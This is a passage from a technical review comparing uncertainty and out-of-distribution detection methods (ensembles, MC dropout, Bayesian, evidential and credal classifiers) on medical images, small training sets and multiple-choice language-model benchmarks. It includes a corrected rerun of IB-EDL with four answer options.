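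None of these tests attacks the RS-NN's credal width or pignistic entropy. The studies covered here also do not compare any credal classifier with a deep ensemble when attacks target each model's own uncertainty scores, though such a comparison may exist elsewhere.

For credal sets built from an ensemble, the results of Ledda and colleagues allow a partial prediction. If the probabilities that $M$ members give a class have a variance of $v$, the width of the credal wrapper's interval for that class cannot exceed

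$$\sqrt{2Mv}$$

With five members and a variance of 0.000001, the members' probabilities for a class can differ by at most about 0.003. An attack that makes the members agree this closely therefore shrinks the credal set almost to a single point, which also lowers the entropy difference and the generalized Hartley measure. A weaker attack might leave one member disagreeing with the rest, which would keep the interval wide while reducing MI. Credal scores could have an advantage in that case, but none of these studies measured it.

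## Tests on medical images, small training sets and language models

Most unfamiliar inputs arise from ordinary causes, such as a ruler in a photograph or a question on a new subject, rather than from attacks. Rankings from the standard image datasets may not hold for these inputs. For example, Wang and colleagues found that the entropy difference beat mutual information (MI) on CIFAR-10 but did worse on photographs of ships. The studies of medical images, small training sets and language models are less complete than the standard image benchmarks, and each covers only some of the families of classifiers.

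### Rulers and annotations in medical images

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, used photographs of skin lesions, some of which show a ruler, and ultrasound images of breasts, some of which carry annotations. They trained ResNet-18 and VGG16 networks on the images without these artefacts and treated the 478 images with artefacts as out-of-distribution (OOD). An image with a ruler still has a correct diagnosis, so they could measure both how well a score separates images with artefacts from those without and how well it separates wrong diagnoses from right ones. The table gives both AUROCs for ResNet-18, averaged over five training runs.

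| Score | Skin, OOD | Skin, errors | Ultrasound, OOD | Ultrasound, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, highest softmax probability | 0.493 | 0.640 | 0.558 | 0.663 |
| Plain network, energy | 0.485 | 0.636 | 0.576 | 0.698 |
| MC dropout, MI | 0.495 | 0.640 | 0.558 | 0.667 |
| Deep ensemble, highest softmax probability | 0.499 | 0.642 | 0.560 | 0.664 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.769 | 0.621 | 0.771 | 0.527 |

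The held-out sets without artefacts contain only about 140 skin images and 55 ultrasound images, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. The ensemble and MC dropout are close to chance at detecting the artefacts. Mahalanobis distance, which uses the network's features instead of its output, is far better, and it is also the best method by a wide margin with VGG16.

MC dropout's MI gives almost exactly the same results as the entropy of a single network. One possible reason is that the dropout passes differ by similar small amounts on every image. With two classes, if the gap between the logits has the same small variance $\sigma^2$ across passes for every image, then

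$$\mathrm{MI} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma^2\, p\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability of the first class. This ranks images exactly as entropy does, so the extra passes add no information.

To see how the artefacts affect a diagnosis, Anthony and Kamnitsas covered each one with a patch from the same image and compared the network's predictions before and after. They found that an artefact can make the network more confident, for instance if it resembles an intensity pattern that the network associates with one diagnosis. They illustrate this with only two skin images, but the AUROCs near 0.5 indicate that the network was, on the whole, no more uncertain about skin images with rulers than about the others.

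The success of Mahalanobis distance depends partly on knowing which layer to measure it in. Anthony and Kamnitsas chose an early layer because previous work had found that artefacts such as rulers are easiest to detect there. Someone who doesn't know what kind of artefact to expect has less reason to pick that layer. Another feature-based score, which uses Gram matrices, reached 0.723 on the skin images with VGG16 but only 0.536 with ResNet-18.

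The study includes no evidential or credal classifier and no change of hospital, scanner or disease, so its results can't be used to rank the families of methods on medical images. Energy detected the rulers no better than softmax probability did. This is weak evidence that vacuity wouldn't either, since energy and vacuity can rank inputs identically, but an evidential loss might have changed the logits. A posterior network might detect a ruler if its encoder preserves that information.

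### Detecting errors is a different task

Of the scores in the table, Mahalanobis distance was the best at finding artefacts and the worst at finding wrong diagnoses. Even a perfect detector for one of these tasks can be poor at the other. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 familiar images right and 70 of 100 images with an artefact. A perfect OOD detector scores every artefact image above every familiar one, but if it ranks images randomly within each group, its AUROC for errors is only 0.66. Likewise, a perfect error detector that ranks images randomly within the correct and incorrect predictions has an AUROC of only 0.60 for OOD images.

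The image benchmarks mostly hide this difference because their OOD images show classes absent from training, so every prediction on them is wrong. If the 100 artefact images in the example showed such classes instead, the perfect OOD detector's AUROC for detecting errors would rise to 0.95.

It is debatable whether a detector should flag a ruler. An image with a ruler is in-distribution by the wider definition in *OpenOOD v1.5*, so a good detector would accept it. Anthony and Kamnitsas object that some diagnoses were right only because of the artefact and became wrong once they removed it. A detector scores better on an error-based metric by accepting those diagnoses, although they could be wrong in another clinic where rulers appeared with different conditions. Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend rejecting images first by Mahalanobis distance and then by softmax probability. In their tests,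 this left more accurate predictions and fewer images with artefacts, but it rejected more images.

In *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023) studied image classifiers and BERT-type language models and attributed the evidential signal to a bias towards misclassified inputs. They suspect that the KL penalty causes this bias by tying epistemic uncertainty to aleatoric uncertainty. This is consistent with the high vacuity that a heavy penalty can give to ambiguous inputs. Such vacuity could help detect misclassifications and still be a mediocre OOD score.

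### Small training sets

Epistemic uncertainty should matter most when training data are scarce. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained variational Bayesian neural networks (BNNs) on 500 to 5,000 images and drew 500 sets of weights for each prediction. On MNIST digits, they trained small networks from scratch. On CIFAR-10, they used a ResNet-18 whose prior was built from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The plain network also started from pretrained weights. The table gives the AUROC averaged over four OOD sets.

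| Training set | Accuracy, BNN and plain network | Plain network, entropy | BNN, MI | BNN, entropy | BNN, highest average logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 500 images | 92.6%, 84.2% | 0.468 | 0.867 | 0.858 | 0.892 |
| MNIST, 1,000 images | 95.2%, 88.3% | 0.733 | 0.904 | 0.918 | 0.935 |
| MNIST, 5,000 images | 97.9%, 97.0% | 0.794 | 0.953 | 0.956 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 images | 88.0%, 86.1% | 0.905 | 0.687 | 0.912 | 0.926 |

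The OOD set Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, distorts the MNIST averages. The plain network's AUROC on it rises from 0.145 to 0.858 and then falls to 0.717 as the training set grows. Without Omniglot, the BNN's MI leads the plain network's entropy by 0.27 with 500 images, 0.20 with 1,000 and 0.12 with 5,000, so the Bayesian advantage grows as data become scarcer. The BNN is also more accurate, but under the assumptions used earlier for random-set networks, its higher accuracy would explain only about 0.04 of the lead at 500 images.

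However, this is not due to MI. The entropy of the BNN's average prediction does about as well on MNIST and far better on CIFAR-10, where MI falls to 0.687. Raina and Schmah attribute the fall to the simple Gaussian prior they used for CIFAR-10, since the MNIST prior was a more flexible mixture of two Gaussians. The prior is only one possible cause, because the two experiments also differ in network, images and pretraining.

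In the CIFAR-10 test on textures, MI failed because it was higher for more than half of the familiar CIFAR-10 images than for most textures. Its AUROC was 0.564, yet a threshold that caught 95% of the textures flagged only 55% of the CIFAR-10 images. The other 45% or so, the easiest ones, therefore had lower MI than almost every texture. For the AUROC to be as low as 0.564, the flagged images must have had higher MI than a randomly chosen texture more than three quarters of the time.

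With pretrained weights, the Bayesian gain nearly disappears. When both networks are scored by entropy, the BNN is only 0.007 better than the plain network on CIFAR-10. When both are scored by their highest logit, it is 0.019 better (0.926 against 0.907). People with few labelled images often start from pretrained weights, so the results with pretrained weights may be more relevant to them.

The study includes no ensembles and no evidential or credal classifiers. Unfortunately, this means it can't test the theoretical prediction that a Bayesian posterior widens when the training set is small, while the target of evidential training stays the same.

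### Evidential language models and a miscounted option

An evidential classifier needs a fixed list of classes, so researchers usually test evidential language models on multiple-choice questions. They fine-tune the model to answer with a letter and treat the logits of the letters as the classes. Li, Rügamer and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning*, add an information bottleneck, which limits how much evidence the model can produce. Their method, IB-EDL, has three steps:

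1. For each answer, the model outputs a mean $\mu_k$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_k$ in place of a single logit.
2. It draws 20 noisy logits from that Gaussian. In training, softplus turns each draw into evidence. At test time, the model averages the draws first.
3. The training loss includes a penalty, multiplied by a chosen weight, for the KL divergence of the Gaussians from a standard one:

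$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(\mu_k^2 + \sigma_k^2 - 1 - 2\ln \sigma_k\right)$$

With $\sigma_k = 1$, the penalty is 2 for a mean of 2 and 50 for a mean of 10, so large evidence incurs a large penalty even for the correct answer.

Li, Rügamer and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions with four answer options. The OOD questions came from the Challenge and Easy parts of ARC, another set of science questions, and from CommonsenseQA. The reported AUROCs for IB-EDL were around 0.9, about 0.3 higher than those of a deep ensemble, MC dropout and a Laplace approximation, which is the largest lead of any evidential method discussed so far.

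McNamara found that the released code gave the ARC questions five options, although 99.5% of them have four. CommonsenseQA does have five options, so it also differs from OpenBookQA, which has four. The five-option setting for ARC seems to have come from the code of an earlier Laplace method and spread to several projects. McNamara reran the released code with four options everywhere, leaving out CommonsenseQA questions whose correct answer was the fifth option.

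| Method and score | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, highest probability, published | 0.627 | 0.582 | 0.638 |
| MC dropout, highest probability, published | 0.628 | 0.583 | 0.641 |
| Laplace approximation, highest probability, published | 0.621 | 0.561 | 0.633 |
| Evidential (2018 loss), vacuity, published | 0.790 | 0.748 | 0.776 |
| IB-EDL, vacuity, published | 0.926 | 0.948 | 0.855 |
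| Evidential (2018 loss), vacuity, four options | 0.601 | 0.546 | 0.650 |
| IB-EDL, vacuity, four options | 0.670 | 0.596 | 0.597 |

With four options, the evidential models score about the same as the published ensemble, dropout and Laplace models. McNamara argues that the wrong setting does not affect comparisons between methods, because the code applied it to all of them. That seems doubtful because an evidential model adds 1 to every Dirichlet parameter, so a fifth option always takes some probability from the leading answer. With evidence of 10 for one answer and none for the others, the leading probability falls from 0.79 to 0.73. A softmax model can give the fifth option almost no probability. McNamara did not rescore the other methods, so the size of this effect is unknown, but the effect would explain why only the evidential models lost such a large lead.

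The corrected figures come from one training run per method, and McNamara's reimplementation differs from the released code by up to 0.14. The reimplementation gives equally weak results on ARC. With another model, Qwen3.5-9B, IB-EDL's vacuity scored 0.406 on ARC-Easy, which is below chance. These scores may mostly reflect how difficult the questions are. Llama3-8B models fine-tuned on each dataset answered about 92% of ARC-Easy questions correctly, 89% of OpenBookQA and 80% of ARC-Challenge. If ARC-Easy is the easiest of the three, a model would be confident about ARC-Easy questions however unfamiliar they are.

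University and school mathematics questions were easier to detect. With four options, the standard evidential model's vacuity scored 0.88 to 0.92 across the three sets of tests, but its highest probability did equally well. IB-EDL's vacuity did worse than its highest probability in all three sets, by as much as 0.21 with Qwen3.5-9B. Vacuity had no clear advantage over ordinary confidence in any of McNamara's tests.

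The correction does not undermine IB-EDL's main purpose, calibration on familiar questions. On OpenBookQA, its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 2.3%, or about 3% in McNamara's reruns, compared with 10.1% for the ensemble.

### Random-set and credal language models

Mubashar, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Random-Set Large Language Models*, extend random-set networks to text. Their model assigns belief to single tokens and to clusters of tokens with similar embeddings. They use the uncertainty of the most uncertain token as the uncertainty of the whole answer, and credal width to look for hallucinations, so this tests error detection. They compared their model only with the standard versions of the same models. They say they left out ensembles, MC dropout and similar methods because those need several runs or changed prompts, while theirs is a complete training procedure,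 but these differences don't prevent a comparison by AUROC.

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) come closer to the comparison needed here in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*. They fine-tune several LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, on one frozen language model. The adapters' predictions give each answer a probability interval, as in the credal wrapper. The model commits to an answer only if that answer's lowest probability exceeds the highest probability of every alternative. For example, if answer A ranges from 0.55 to 0.80 and B from 0.10 to 0.40, the model answers A. If one adapter instead gave B a probability of 0.60, the intervals would overlap and the model would return both answers.

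On multiple-choice questions, the models committed to an answer in 87–92% of cases with the original context and 65–71% with a corrupted one. Treating a failure to commit as a sign of corruption would catch about a third of the corrupted questions and wrongly flag about a tenth of the others. That corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.6, though a model may still be able to answer correctly when the context is useless. The continuous credal score can do better than this yes-or-no rule. It beat every baseline at detecting corruption with Gemma-2-9B, but Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin do not claim the same for Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B.

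The credal models did better at selective answering. When all methods answered the same share of open-ended questions with context, the credal models were up to 19 percentage points more accurate than semantic entropy and a Laplace approximation on CoQA, and up to 9.5 points more accurate on TriviaQA. These results concern errors on familiar kinds of question and don't show whether the models can recognise unfamiliar ones.

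### Stored datasets and real use

All these results come from stored datasets, not from systems in use. Manchingal describes the "deployment" of a random-set network to classify weather for autonomous racing, but the thesis lists fixed training and test datasets for that application too.

Test sets often contain about as many OOD inputs as familiar ones, while a deployed system may rarely receive one. The BNN that Raina and Schmah trained on CIFAR-10 detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.911 when scored by entropy. At the threshold that caught 95% of the house numbers, it flagged 32% of the familiar images. If 100 of every 10,000 images were house numbers, it would catch 95 of them and raise nearly 3,200 false alarms, so only about 3% of its alarms would be correct.
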